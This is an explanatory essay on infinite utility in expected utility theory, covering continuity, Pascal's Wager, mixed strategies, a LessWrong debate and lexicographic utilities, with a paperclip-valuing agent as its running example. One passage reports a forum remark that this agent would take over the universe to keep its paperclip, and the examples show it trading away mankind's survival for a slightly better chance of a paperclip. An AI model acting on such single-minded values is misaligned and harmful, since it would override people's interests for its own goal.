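# Infinite utility and testable predictions: what follows from saying that an agent values one outcome infinitely

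## What does it mean to value one outcome infinitely?

In decision theory, an agent values an outcome infinitely when it would take any chance of that outcome, however small, over any ordinary good. The agent can be anything that chooses among options, such as a person, a firm or an imaginary creature. In his famous wager, Pascal argued that even a small chance of eternal happiness outweighs whatever a person gives up in this world to live religiously.

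The claim that an agent values one outcome infinitely is hard to check, because values can't be observed directly. An observer sees only a finite number of the agent's choices, and an agent that valued the same outcome enormously but finitely might make the same choices every time. To work out what, if anything, the word "infinitely" adds, we first need to know how to get from choices to numbers. The standard account is expected utility theory.

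### From choices to numbers

The theory starts from an agent's preferences among lotteries. A lottery is an option described by the probability it gives to each outcome. For example, a 30% chance of a paperclip and otherwise nothing is a lottery, and so is a paperclip for certain. An agent prefers lottery A to lottery B if it would choose A when it could have either, and it is indifferent between them if it would be equally willing to take either.

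The expected utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If a paperclip has utility 5 and getting nothing has utility 0, a 30% chance of a paperclip has an expected utility of 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 0 = 1.5. An agent that gives a cup of coffee utility 1 will therefore choose the gamble over the coffee.

Mongin (1997), in *Expected Utility Theory*, traces the first systematic use of this rule to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738. Bernoulli wanted to explain why people offer so little for the St Petersburg game, which pays 2 guilders with probability 1/2, 4 guilders with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Each term adds one guilder to the average payout, so the average is infinite. Bernoulli proposed that people instead average the utility of the money, which he took to grow like the logarithm of the sum. This average is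 finite and, if we ignore the player's existing wealth, equals the utility of 4 guilders.

In the St Petersburg game, every prize is finite, but the average prize is infinite because the list of possible outcomes is endless. An unbounded utility function gives every outcome a finite value but has no upper limit, so it leads to the same problem in lotteries with endlessly many outcomes. An agent that values one outcome infinitely is odd in a different way, which appears even with only three outcomes and a single chance.

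### The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms

Economists still rely on the argument John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) for why an agent's choices should follow a probability-weighted average of utilities. They begin with assumptions about preferences and derive the utility function from them, as EconPort's *Von Neumann-Morganstern Expected Utility Theory* explains. Their theory deals with risk, where the problem specifies the probabilities. In 1954, Leonard Savage extended the result to agents that have to supply their own probabilities.

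Modern treatments usually list four axioms. Completeness means that, for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C. Neither has much to do with risk in particular, so Mongin passes over them quickly.

An agent satisfies independence if it prefers A to B exactly when it prefers the mixture "A with probability p, otherwise C" to "B with probability p, otherwise C", for any C and any p above zero, however small. For example, suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, and a coin flip decides whether it gets its drink or nothing. If the agent satisfies independence, it still prefers the gamble with tea, because the two gambles differ only in the drink. Mongin points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated this axiom explicitly. Work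 by Marschak and by Herstein and Milnor in the early 1950s first derived the formula from axioms in the form that decision theorists now use.

Most of the later argument about the theory has been about independence. The French economist Maurice Allais asked people to choose between 100 million francs for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most took the certain money. He then offered an 11% chance of 100 million or a 10% chance of 500 million, with nothing otherwise, and most chose the gamble on 500 million. No utility function fits both answers. Without the 89% chance that the options in each pair share, both questions reduce to comparing 0.11 × U(100) with 0.10 × U(500) + 0.01 × U(0), and the majority answered them in opposite ways. Allais thought that people could have good reasons for this. Their choices violate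 independence, but they are no evidence that anybody values anything infinitely, because the axiom relevant to infinite value is the last one.

Continuity, also called the Archimedean axiom, applies whenever an agent prefers X to B and B to A. It requires that some lottery between X and A be better than B, and that another be worse than B. So if the agent prefers a paperclip to coffee and coffee to nothing, there must be a chance of a paperclip high enough that it would give up the coffee, and a chance low enough that it would keep the coffee. The first requirement rules out an A so bad that any risk of it, however small, makes the lottery worse than B, and the second rules out an X so good that any chance of it, however small, makes the lottery better than B. Mongin writes that continuity "has some empirical content but plays mostly a technical role". That seems fair for most of economics,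 but the question of infinite value is entirely about that empirical content.

### What the theorem delivers

An agent that satisfies all four axioms behaves as if it had a utility function U, which attaches a real number to each outcome, and as if it always chose the lottery with the greatest expected utility. (In its basic form the theorem covers lotteries with finitely many outcomes; endless ones like the St Petersburg game need further assumptions.)

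The construction behind the theorem shows where infinite value causes a problem. Let X be the best outcome and A the worst, with utilities 1 and 0. The utility of any outcome B in between is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery that gives X with probability p and A otherwise. The axioms guarantee that such a p exists, and continuity is the axiom that rules out a gap where the indifference point should be. Independence then allows the theorist to replace every outcome in a complicated lottery with its matching chance of X, which reduces each lottery to one overall chance of X. The agent picks the lottery with the highest overall chance, which is its expected utility.

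The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. Any function V = aU + b, with a positive, fits the agent's choices equally well, and no other function does. Economists say that utility is unique up to a positive linear transformation, which means that the unit and the zero point can be chosen freely, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. For example, an agent might have utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for coffee and 5 for a paperclip. Doubling them and adding 100 gives 100, 102 and 110. The number 5 depends on the scale, so it isn't a fact about the agent. But coffee is one fifth of the way from nothing to a paperclip on both scales, and this is a fact about the agent's choices, because it means the agent will swap its coffee for a chance of a paperclip if the chance is better than one in five.

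This is also why utility here summarizes choices and does not measure feeling. Mongin describes how economists argued in the 1950s over whether it measures anything more. Suppose an agent prefers an even chance of c or c″ to having c′ for certain, where c is the best of the three and c″ the worst. Then ½U(c) + ½U(c″) > U(c′), which rearranges to U(c) − U(c′) > U(c′) − U(c″). This doesn't show that the agent wants c over c′ more strongly than it wants c′ over c″, because the inequality is derived from a choice about a gamble, and an agent with a taste for gambling could make that choice without any such difference in how strongly it wants things. Measuring strength of preference would require further axioms. Mongin reports as standard doctrine that utilities don't measure it, though some economists, prominently John Harsanyi, went on reading the numbers as true intensities.

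Saying that an agent values a paperclip infinitely is therefore a claim about which lotteries it would choose. The agent need not feel an infinite longing for the paperclip, or feel anything at all.

### Ranking an outcome first and valuing it infinitely

Let X be the outcome in question, and suppose an agent prefers B to A but would give up a certain B for any chance of X above zero, with A otherwise. The method above can't then assign B a real number as its utility. B's utility can't be 0, because that would make B only as good as A. It can't be a positive number p either, because B would then be exactly as good as a chance p of X, and the agent prefers the chance. The construction fails because the agent's preferences violate continuity, since no chance of X above zero is low enough for the agent to keep B.

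So the utilities the theorem yields are always finite. "Infinite utility" refers to a pattern of preference that the theorem excludes, and describing that pattern with numbers requires extending the theory. One extension, lexicographic utility, replaces the single number with a list of utilities that the agent compares in order.

People sometimes say "infinitely valuable" when they only mean "better than anything else", a much weaker claim that is true of any agent's favourite outcome. Suppose three agents all prefer a paperclip to coffee and coffee to nothing. On a scale where coffee is worth 1 and nothing is worth 0, the first gives the paperclip utility 2, the second gives it a million, and the third values it infinitely. All three make the same choices when the outcomes are certain, but they can differ when choosing between a cup of coffee and some chance of a paperclip (and nothing otherwise).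 The first gives up the coffee only if the chance is above one half, the second if it is above one in a million, and the third for any chance at all. Their shared ranking of the outcomes doesn't determine how large a chance each agent requires.

The agent with utility a million is one example of a finite rival. Such an agent gives outcome X a large finite weight W, on a scale where a stated ordinary good is worth 1. Its threshold is a 1/W chance of X. Raising W lowers the threshold towards zero, but never to zero.

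### An argument on LessWrong

A discussion thread called *The Irrationality Game* contains an unusually compact version of the dispute over whether any of this is testable. Will Newsome, a member of the rationality forum LessWrong, opened the thread on 3 October 2010, according to the forum's index of posts (LessWrong, 2010). He invited people to post beliefs they thought other members would find unreasonable, and reversed the usual voting, so that readers voted a comment up when they disagreed with it.

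One participant objected to talk of infinite utility in general. They described utility as "a measure of preference", and preference as a theoretical construct for predicting what someone will decide and do. They argued that nobody could gain infinite utility from anything, because that person would have to be willing and able to give up infinite resources or opportunities to get it. They allowed an exception for hyperinflation so severe that governments print banknotes with aleph numbers, the sizes of infinite sets, on them.

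Another participant replied that willingness is enough, because what an agent wants may be trivially easy to get. In the participant's example, an agent named Clippet assigns infinite utility to having one paperclip and is willing to do anything to make sure of it, but she simply has a paperclip. The participant added that Clippet would probably still take over the universe to stop anyone taking it away. The participant thought infinite utilities were stupid, but not impossible.

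The reply is right on this first point, and the axioms help to show why. The argument from resources treats an outcome's utility as the most that an agent would give up for it. Any real agent has finite resources, so an observer who looks only at what it gives up will never see an infinite value. This limits one kind of evidence but doesn't make the preference impossible. In expected utility theory, choices between chances reveal how strongly an agent prefers an outcome, and an agent doesn't need infinite wealth to prefer a one-in-a-billion chance of a paperclip to a cup of coffee.

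The first writer then changed the objection to a much better one. Clippet applies vast but finite resources to getting and keeping her paperclip. The writer claimed that an agent with finite utilities would do everything she does. Such an agent could assign utility 1 to having at least one paperclip and 0 to everything else, or it could value one thing vastly more than the sum of all the others. The writer concluded that the theory that someone has infinite utility "makes no meaningful predictions".

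A commenter replied that the infinite theory is no better or worse than the theory with 1 and 0, since rescaling turns the first into the second and shrinks all finite values to zero. Another comment introduced "Kind Clippet", who also gets 1 unit of utility if mankind survives the next century. According to that comment, Kind Clippet would help mankind whenever she could do so without reducing her chance of the paperclip, and so would behave differently from Clippet. Others in the thread doubted that such a case could ever arise, or said that infinity plus one is just infinity.

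The exchange is informal and skips steps. For example, its appeal to rescaling goes beyond what the theorem permits. Positive linear transformations multiply utilities by a positive real number, and no real number turns ∞ into 1. The two agents may still choose alike, but an argument for that has to be based on their choices.

### What counts as a prediction

The thread switches between two meanings of "makes no meaningful predictions." A theory about an agent makes a prediction when, given the agent's options and the probabilities the agent assigns to the outcomes, at least one choice would show the theory to be wrong. A theory that allowed every choice in every situation would predict nothing. The formal counterpart is empirical content, the set of possible finite observations that a theory rules out.

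The objector's argument doesn't show that the infinite theory of Clippet is untestable. An agent that scores a paperclip 1 and everything else 0 is about as predictable as an agent can be, because it takes the option with the highest probability of a paperclip. If Clippet always acts as that agent does, the infinite theory makes all the same predictions. The objector can still reasonably claim that none of these predictions differ from those of a finite theory, which would make the infinite theory redundant but not untestable.

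Even ordinary predictions depend on many assumptions. Mongin observes that experiments on risky choice bear on the theory only if we make delicate auxiliary assumptions, such as that the subject understands probability and that the rewards are neither too small nor too large. If we don't know the agent's beliefs, a surprising choice may mean that it has different values than we thought, or only that it assigns different probabilities to the outcomes.

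The LessWrong exchange leaves three claims to test:

1. An agent that values outcome X infinitely acts exactly like a one-zero agent, which has utility 1 for X and 0 for everything else.
2. It acts exactly like an agent that gives X some large finite weight W and also cares about other things.
3. If it has lesser values, meaning anything that it cares about other than X, they never show in what it does.

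The thread compares an infinite agent both to a one-zero agent and to an agent with a large finite weight, but these comparisons are harder to reconcile than the thread suggests. A one-zero agent has no lesser values, while an agent with a large finite weight does and might sometimes act on them. Since those two agents could choose differently, an infinite agent can't match both in every possible choice.

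### Three acts and a paperclip

In a numerical version of the Kind Clippet example, the agent values having a paperclip infinitely and mankind's survival at 1, and having both is worth the sum. The agent can choose among three acts and knows the probabilities.

| | Probability of the paperclip | Probability that mankind survives |
|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Act 2 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Act 3 | 0.91 | 0 |

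Each act is a lottery over four outcomes: the paperclip and survival, the paperclip alone, survival alone, and neither. The table doesn't show how often the paperclip and survival occur together, but this doesn't affect expected utility for an agent with finite utilities, because the values add. Its expected utility is the probability of the paperclip times the paperclip's utility, plus the probability of survival times 1.

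Acts 1 and 2 give the same chance of the paperclip, but mankind does far better under Act 2. Compared with Act 2, Act 3 raises the chance of the paperclip by one percentage point but gives up an 80% chance that mankind survives.

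## What follows if infinity is put directly into the expected utility formula?

The most direct way to describe an agent that values outcome X infinitely is to write ∞ for the utility of X and leave the expected utility formula as it is. This version, literal infinity, needs some rules of arithmetic, because ∞ isn't a real number. *Infinity in Pascal's Wager* lists the usual ones:

- ∞ plus any finite number is ∞.
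- ∞ times any positive number is ∞.
- ∞ times 0 is 0.
- ∞ minus ∞ is undefined.

Any chance of X outweighs every ordinary good because ∞ multiplied by any positive number is still ∞. A one-in-a-trillion chance of a paperclip, for example, has an expected utility of ∞, which is more than the utility of a cup of coffee. ∞ − ∞ is undefined because any value would contradict the other rules. If it were 0, then subtracting ∞ from both sides of ∞ + 1 = ∞ would give 1 = 0.

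The agent with three acts to choose from gives the paperclip utility ∞ and mankind's survival utility 1, so its expected utilities are:

- Act 1: 0.90 × ∞ + 0.10 × 1 = ∞
- Act 2: 0.90 × ∞ + 0.80 × 1 = ∞
- Act 3: 0.91 × ∞ + 0 × 1 = ∞

All three acts have infinite expected utility, so they tie. Mankind's chance of survival, whether 10% or 80%, doesn't separate Acts 1 and 2, because adding a finite number to ∞ leaves it unchanged. Act 3 ties with them because 0.91 × ∞ is no larger than 0.90 × ∞. The agent is supposed to want a paperclip above everything else, yet under the formula it has no reason to take the act most likely to produce one.

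Some of these ties occur even without uncertainty. Having the paperclip while mankind survives is worth ∞ + 1, which equals ∞, so an agent certain to have the paperclip would be indifferent to whether mankind survived. We therefore can't describe Kind Clippet by giving the paperclip literally infinite utility, because she helps mankind whenever doing so doesn't lower her chance of getting the paperclip.

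Valuing any outcome infinitely violates continuity, but putting ∞ directly into the expected utility formula also violates independence. Suppose the agent values a paperclip infinitely and prefers tea to coffee. A coin flip between a paperclip and tea has an expected utility of ∞, and so does a coin flip between a paperclip and coffee. The agent is therefore indifferent between the two gambles, although independence requires it to prefer the one with tea.

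These ties are also unusually hard to observe. Normally, an observer can test whether an agent is indifferent between two options by adding a small bonus to one of them, since an indifferent agent should then choose that one. Here the bonus has no effect, because ∞ plus any small bonus is still ∞. The theory is consistent with the agent continuing to choose Act 2 or switching to Act 1 tomorrow.

### Pascal's Wager as a decision problem

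Philosophers discovered most of the consequences of these ties while arguing about Pascal's Wager. Pascal left the argument as notes in his *Pensées*, and the modern reconstruction is a decision table in which a, b and c are any finite numbers:

| | God exists (probability p) | God does not exist (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | a |
| Wager against God | b | c |

Pascal knew that people can't believe in God at will. In *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, Hájek (2003) takes wagering for God to mean resolving to believe, adopting a way of life that fosters belief, and keeping to it until death.

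The argument has three premises: a rational person gives God's existence some positive probability p, the utilities are those in the table, and a rational person chooses the act with the greatest expected utility when there is one. Under the formula, the expected utility of wagering for God is p × ∞ + (1 − p) × a = ∞, while that of wagering against is p × b + (1 − p) × c, which is finite. So a rational person must wager for God.

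It doesn't matter how small p is, as long as it is above 0 and not infinitely small. This gives the argument its force, since Pascal doesn't have to persuade a sceptic that God is likely to exist. A strict atheist can avoid the conclusion by setting p at exactly 0. The choice then depends on whether a is larger than c, and nothing in the argument shows that it is.

### Tossing a coin over the Wager

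In 1983, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey pointed out a general problem with infinite utility. An agent would surely prefer an act with a 0.99 chance of heaven to one with a 0.01 chance, but both have infinite expected utility, so the formula ranks them joint first. In 1986, Antony Duff applied this problem to Pascal's Wager, and Hájek developed it into an argument that the Wager is invalid, meaning that its conclusion doesn't follow from its premises.

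Suppose a person tosses a fair coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. The expected utility of this plan is ½ × ∞ + ½ × (p × b + (1 − p) × c), which is again ∞. Game theorists call such a plan a mixed strategy, because it leaves the choice between two acts to chance. *Surreal Decisions* (2021) emphasizes that the expected utility is still infinite however unlikely heads is. A person could wager for God only if a die lands on 6, or only if a particular lottery ticket wins, and the plan would have the same expected utility as wagering outright.

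Decision theorists conventionally list only the basic acts in a table and assume that all mixtures of them are also available. Hájek cites this convention to answer the possible objection that he has added rows to Pascal's table and so disputed a premise. He also concedes that it matters little whether his criticism is described as disputing a premise, because Pascal's argument fails either way.

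The coin isn't necessary either. Hájek argues that whatever a person does, there is some chance that they will end up wagering for God. Someone who ignores the question and goes for a beer might still be converted later, and so might a practising devil worshipper. Any such chance multiplied by ∞ is ∞, so every act has the same, maximal expected utility. Jackson and Rogers, in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, give the example of tying a shoe. They also quote Duff's conclusion that he has no reason to try to make himself more likely to believe, since the expected value of his actions is already infinite.

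Hájek claims that every act has some chance of leading to the Wager. He supports this with regularity, the principle that a rational agent gives probability 0 only to contradictions. A future conversion is not a contradiction, so a regular agent must give it some probability. Regularity is contested, but Hájek needs only the much weaker assumption that the agent in question, for whatever reason, gives each of its options some chance of leading to the infinite prize.

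The ties also arise for people who think Pascal's premises are probably false. Hájek calls this "Pascal's Revenge", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*. If a person gives even a tiny probability to the premises being true, that probability times ∞ is ∞. Similarly, if an agent is almost certain that a paperclip is worth 5 but gives a one-in-a-million probability to its being worth ∞, any act that might produce a paperclip has infinite expected utility.

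Hájek treats the result as a reduction to absurdity. If all acts were equally good, practical reasoning would be useless. It plainly isn't, so we must reject either decision theory or this use of infinite utility. His argument is about what agents ought to do. If literal infinity is instead meant to describe what an agent does, the main problem with universal ties is that the description predicts nothing, because an agent for which all acts tie could do any of them.

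### What literal infinity still forbids

Suppose the agent gets a fourth option, Act 4, under which mankind certainly survives but has no chance of getting a paperclip. Its expected utility is 0 × ∞ + 1 × 1 = 1. Under literal infinity, the agent must not choose Act 4 while Acts 1, 2 and 3 are available, since each is worth ∞. In general, the agent must not choose an act with no chance of X when another act has some chance of it. If none of its acts has any chance of X, it must choose by its finite utilities, as an ordinary agent would.

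The general statement holds only if the agent's lesser values give every lottery a finite expected utility. If those values are unbounded, the agent could face a version of the St Petersburg game that pays in utility. The game offers no chance of a paperclip, but it has infinitely many possible prizes, each finite, and its expected utility is infinite. If a paperclip has literally infinite utility, the game has the same expected utility as getting a paperclip for certain. It also has the same expected utility as a half chance of playing it, or as the same game with every prize doubled. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) argues that treating all lotteries with infinite expectations as equivalent may be as much of a mistake as treating all lotteries with finite expectations as equivalent.

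Apart from that exception, the theory makes testable predictions. If we knew that an agent believed Act 1 had some chance of producing a paperclip and Act 4 had none, then a single choice of Act 4 over Act 1 would refute the claim that the agent values the paperclip at ∞ and maximizes expected utility.

But the probabilities in the formula are the agent's own, and the refutation works only if one of them is exactly 0. An agent that picks Act 4 may think there is a small chance that a grateful survivor will hand it a paperclip. If so, Act 4 is also worth ∞, and the choice is allowed. Under regularity, the agent must give this outcome some positive probability, because getting a paperclip after Act 4 involves no contradiction. The theory can rule out a choice only if the agent gives the chosen act no chance of X, and a regular agent has no such acts. No finite record of its choices could then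 conflict with literal infinity, so the theory has no empirical content.

The objector on LessWrong had a different problem in mind, which was that some finite theory predicts everything the infinite theory does. When literal infinity is applied to a regular agent, the infinite theory makes no predictions for a finite theory to match.

### Adding an infinitely bad outcome

Suppose the agent also regards being melted down for scrap as infinitely bad, with utility −∞. An act with a 90% chance of a paperclip and a 1% chance of being melted down has an expected utility of 0.90 × ∞ + 0.01 × (−∞), or ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. It remains undefined even if the risk of being melted down falls to one in a billion, because any positive probability times −∞ is still −∞.

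When acts tie at ∞, the formula ranks each of them among the best, but it can't rank an act whose expectation is undefined. For a regular agent, every act carries some chance of the paperclip and some chance of the furnace, so every expectation is undefined and the formula ranks nothing. Jackson and Rogers show that this happens in the Wager when several religions and a version of atheism each offer eternal bliss to their adherents and eternal pain to everyone else. Every option then has the expectation ∞ + −∞.

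An infinitely bad outcome can also remove ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mention an apparently valid version by Hájek in which salvation is worth ∞ and damnation −∞. Suppose that wagering for God carries no risk of damnation. Wagering outright is then worth ∞ and wagering against is worth −∞, while the value of tossing a coin to decide is undefined because it mixes the two. Outright wagering is the only one of these acts that the formula ranks highest. However, this result requires the risk of damnation from wagering for God to be exactly zero, and regularity doesn't allow that zero either.

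### Rolling the die again

Monton (2011), in *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager*, replies that the coin-tosser has not considered what happens after the toss. Say a person rolls an n-sided die and will believe in God only if it lands on 1. On any other result, the person is still an unbeliever and faces the same Wager. If rolling the die was rational the first time, it is rational again, and so on until a 1 comes up, which happens after a finite number of rolls with probability 1. Since the person can foresee this, Monton thinks it rational to skip the rolling and choose belief now.

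Hájek anticipated something like this in an endnote, writing that after an unlucky toss the person still has infinite expectation whatever they do next. Monton calls this a mistake and compares the person's position to holding a lottery ticket. A ticket with a 10% chance of $500 is worth $50 before the draw but nothing after it loses.

Monton and Hájek both seem to be right, but about different agents. If someone can come to believe only by deciding to, giving up after a failed roll has finite expected utility, so maximizing expected utility rules it out when the value of the outcome is literally infinite. But if there is some chance of conversion whatever the person does, giving up also has infinite expected utility, as Hájek says. Monton concedes that his argument gives such agents no incentive to try to believe.

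Even for the agents it covers, the reply yields few predictions. They aren't permitted to give up, but at every stage another roll has the same expected utility as wagering outright, so no particular roll is a violation. With a 1,000-sided die, the chance of not having rolled a 1 after 1,000 rolls is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. Getting from "this process will end in belief" to "believe now" takes an extra principle that isn't part of the formula. The reply also works only if the agent gets to choose again. If an agent rolls a die to decide whether to rescue the only paperclip from a lit furnace, it may not get a second roll.

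Monton describes another way out, the delayed strategy, in which a person decides to remain an unbeliever for 50 years and then believe. They may well die first, but as long as there is some chance that they won't, the plan has infinite expected utility today, and no die roll in the meantime changes that. By the same reasoning, an agent that values a paperclip at ∞ can plan to pick one up in 50 years, and an observer who watches it do nothing for the first 49 years has seen no violation.

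Robertson (2012) disputed the claim that the rolling must end in belief. In a sequence described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the person rolls a 4-sided die, then a 9-sided one, then a 16-sided one, with (n + 1)² sides on roll n. Each roll has some chance of success, so each has infinite expected utility. The chance that every roll so far has failed is ¾ × 8/9 × 15/16 and so on, which equals (n + 2) / (2(n + 1)) after n rolls and falls towards one half without reaching it. A person could therefore keep rolling forever, choosing an option with infinite expected utility each time, and still have an even chance of never wagering for God.

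Easwaran and Monton (2012) replied that time is continuous, so the person could fit Robertson's whole sequence into a moment and then start rolling again. They proved that if a person has some chance of wagering at each of uncountably many times (too many to number 1, 2, 3 and so on), then with probability 1 the person wagers at one of them. They admitted that nobody could physically do this, but held that people should do what an idealized version of themselves would end up doing. That may be sound advice, but it can't be tested as a prediction, because an observer sees only finitely many rolls, and any finite run of failures is possible under either side's assumptions.

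### Choosing the highest chance of X

The most natural repair is to add a rule that when several acts have infinite expected utility, the agent should choose the one with the highest probability of the infinite outcome. Schlesinger proposed this in 1994, and Golding proposed a similar rule the same year. *Common objections to Pascal's wager* (2012) answers the mixed-strategies objection in the same way, arguing that rolling a die or drinking a beer is a worse choice than some other act because it is less likely to lead to heaven.

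Few people would disagree with the rule in simple cases. In *Infinite utility*, a message to a mailing list, Bostrom (1998) noted that every human action seems to have infinite expected utility if it might lead to eternal bliss. He added that he would definitely take a 50% chance of heaven over a 1% chance, although the expected utilities are equal. Jackson and Rogers compare a 0.999999 chance of an eternal reward with a 0.000001 chance of the same reward, and conclude that the mixed-strategies objection is "structural, but not substantive".

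With this rule, the theory makes predictions again. The agent must take Act 3, because a 91% chance of a paperclip is better than a 90% chance. If the agent took Act 1 or Act 2 instead, an observer who knew its probabilities could refute the theory. Regularity no longer matters much, since the rule compares the sizes of the chances, which can differ even when none of them is 0.

Sorensen objected in 1994 that the tie-breaking rule is ad hoc. It was added because the formula gave an unwelcome answer, and it lacks the axioms that support maximizing expected utility. Paul Bartha's *Taking Stock of Infinite Value* later offered a foundation for the rule in a theory of relative utilities.

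Stochastic dominance also supports preferring a higher chance of infinite utility. One lottery stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of utility, and a higher chance of reaching some level. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) applies this to a choice between a 1% chance of ∞ and a 10% chance of ∞, each with a payoff of 10 otherwise. The 10% chance dominates even though both expected utilities are infinite, so preferring the higher chance looks much less arbitrary, at least when the options are otherwise alike.

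Dominance doesn't support the full rule, though. Suppose that the paperclip and mankind's survival are independent of each other. The chances of reaching each level of utility are then:

| | Chance of at least 1 (the paperclip or survival) | Chance of ∞ (the paperclip) |
|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Act 2 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Act 3 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Acts 2 and 3 both dominate Act 1, so an agent that respects dominance won't choose Act 1. Neither Act 2 nor Act 3 dominates the other, because Act 3 gives a better chance of the paperclip and Act 2 gives a better chance of getting at least something. Adding dominance to the expected utility formula with literal infinity therefore gives a testable theory, but a weaker one than Schlesinger and Golding proposed. Dominance without the formula would be weaker still. *Exceeding Expectations* points out that it permits an agent to choose a guaranteed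 10 over a 99% chance of 9 and a 1% chance of ∞, even though an agent with infinite values is supposed to take the gamble.

The highest-chance rule does require Act 3, because 0.91 is greater than 0.90. The symbol ∞ only identifies the outcome whose chances are compared, so a theorist could drop it and say that the agent maximizes its chance of a paperclip. The rule doesn't distinguish Act 1 from Act 2, which offer the same chance of a paperclip but very different prospects for mankind. An agent that reliably chooses Act 2 over Act 1 must be using its lesser values when the chances of a paperclip are equal, which neither the formula nor the rule requires.

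## Which theories of infinite value give definite choices?

An agent that values a paperclip infinitely but also cares about mankind should take Act 3. If Act 3 isn't available, it should prefer Act 2 to Act 1. Neither literal infinity nor the highest-chance rule gives both results, but several other theories do. The mathematician Melvin Hausner developed the oldest of these in 1954 by dropping continuity and keeping completeness, transitivity and independence.

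### Utilities as ordered lists

Hausner proved that an agent that satisfies those three axioms still acts as if it maximized expected utility, except that each utility is a list of real numbers instead of a single number. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, state the theorem for finite lists. The agent averages each entry over a lottery's outcomes, weighted by probability, then compares the averaged lists lexicographically, so the first entry that differs determines which lottery it prefers. Conversely, any agent that compares lotteries this way satisfies the three axioms. If one entry is enough, the agent also satisfies continuity, and the result is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

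The paperclip agent needs two entries, one for the paperclip and one for its lesser values. Having the paperclip while mankind survives is worth (1, 1), the paperclip alone (1, 0), survival alone (0, 1), and neither (0, 0). The expected utilities of the acts are:

- Act 1: (0.90, 0.10)
- Act 2: (0.90, 0.80)
- Act 3: (0.91, 0)

Act 3 beats Act 2 because 0.91 is greater than 0.90, so the agent doesn't compare mankind's chances. Act 2 beats Act 1 because their first entries are equal and 0.80 is greater than 0.10. Even a tiny difference between first entries decides the choice. If Act 3 offered a 90.0001% chance of a paperclip instead of 91%, the agent would still take it and give up an 80% chance that mankind survives.

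Lists also restore independence. Let tea be worth (0, 2) and coffee (0, 1). A coin flip between a paperclip and tea is then worth (0.5, 1), and a coin flip between a paperclip and coffee is worth (0.5, 0.5), so the agent prefers the gamble with tea, as independence requires. If the agent tosses a coin to decide whether to pursue the paperclip, the first entry is lower, so this option no longer ties with pursuing the paperclip outright.

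An infinitely bad outcome no longer makes the calculation undefined, but the theorist has to specify how it compares with the paperclip. The earlier act had a 90% chance of a paperclip and a 1% chance of being melted down. If being melted down is as bad as a paperclip is good, the two share an entry, which comes to 0.90 − 0.01 = 0.89. If being melted down is infinitely worse, it needs its own entry ahead of the paperclip's, and the agent will refuse the act whenever another has a lower chance of being melted down.

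### Why dropping continuity leads to lists

Moving from one lottery to another changes the probabilities of the outcomes. Moving from Act 2 to Act 3, for example, adds 0.01 to the chance of a paperclip and subtracts 0.80 from the chance that mankind survives. Independence implies that the agent's attitude to a change doesn't depend on the lottery it starts from. It also implies that shrinking a change, say to a tenth of its size, doesn't alter whether the agent welcomes it. *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2017) proves this step for a very general class of lotteries, including ones with infinitely many outcomes.

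The agent therefore sorts all possible changes into welcome, unwelcome and neutral. By transitivity, one welcome change followed by another is welcome. Geometrically, the welcome changes form a convex cone, and the unwelcome changes form its mirror image. When there are finitely many outcomes, a flat boundary through the point of no change always separates the two cones. This boundary gives the agent's first utility, which rises with every change on the welcome side and falls with every change on the other.

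This leaves the changes that lie exactly on the boundary. Under continuity, the agent would be neutral about all of them, so a single utility would be enough. Without continuity, the agent can welcome some of them and reject others. Because the boundary has one dimension fewer than the space it divides, we can repeat the argument inside it to get a second utility, then a third if necessary, until no dimensions are left. With n outcomes, we need at most n − 1 utilities.

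For the paperclip agent, the boundary consists of the changes that don't affect the chance of a paperclip. Moving from Act 1 to Act 2 is one of these changes, and the second utility ranks it.

Shakerinava and colleagues point out that Hausner's theorem doesn't specify how many entries an agent needs. They give a simple condition under which it needs two: one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every lottery without it, while continuity holds among the lotteries that avoid it. Reversing all the preferences gives the case of a single infinitely good outcome, which also requires two entries.

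More generally, the number of entries depends on how the agent compares differences in value. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* derives the entries by sorting these differences into classes. In the version by McCarthy and colleagues, one difference is infinitesimal relative to another if the agent would give up an almost certain gain of the smaller kind for an arbitrarily small chance of the larger. The shortest list that represents the agent has one entry for each class, so the agent's preferences determine its length.

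Completeness is also necessary for definite choices. McCarthy and colleagues show that an agent that satisfies independence and transitivity but can't compare some pairs of lotteries acts as if it had several lists. It prefers one lottery to another only when no list ranks them the other way. If one list puts the paperclip first and another puts mankind first, both rank Act 2 above Act 1, but they rank Acts 2 and 3 differently. The agent therefore has no preference between Acts 2 and 3, and we can't use the theory to predict which it will choose.

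### Rescaling a list

A list allows more freedom than an ordinary utility function, which is unique up to a choice of unit and zero point. If the list has two entries, the theorist can choose a unit and a zero point for each entry separately, and can also add any multiple of the first entry to the second. In general, if u is the list written as a column, the permitted transformations have the form Au + b, where b is any list of constants and A is a matrix with positive numbers on its diagonal and zeros above it.

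For example, adding 100 times the first entry to the second gives (0.90, 90.10) for Act 1, (0.90, 90.80) for Act 2 and (0.91, 91) for Act 3. Subtracting 100 times the first entry gives (0.90, −89.90), (0.90, −89.20) and (0.91, −91). Act 3 has the highest second entry after the addition and the lowest after the subtraction, but the ranking of the acts is the same in every version. This is because the second entry only matters when the first entries are equal, and then both second entries change by the same amount.

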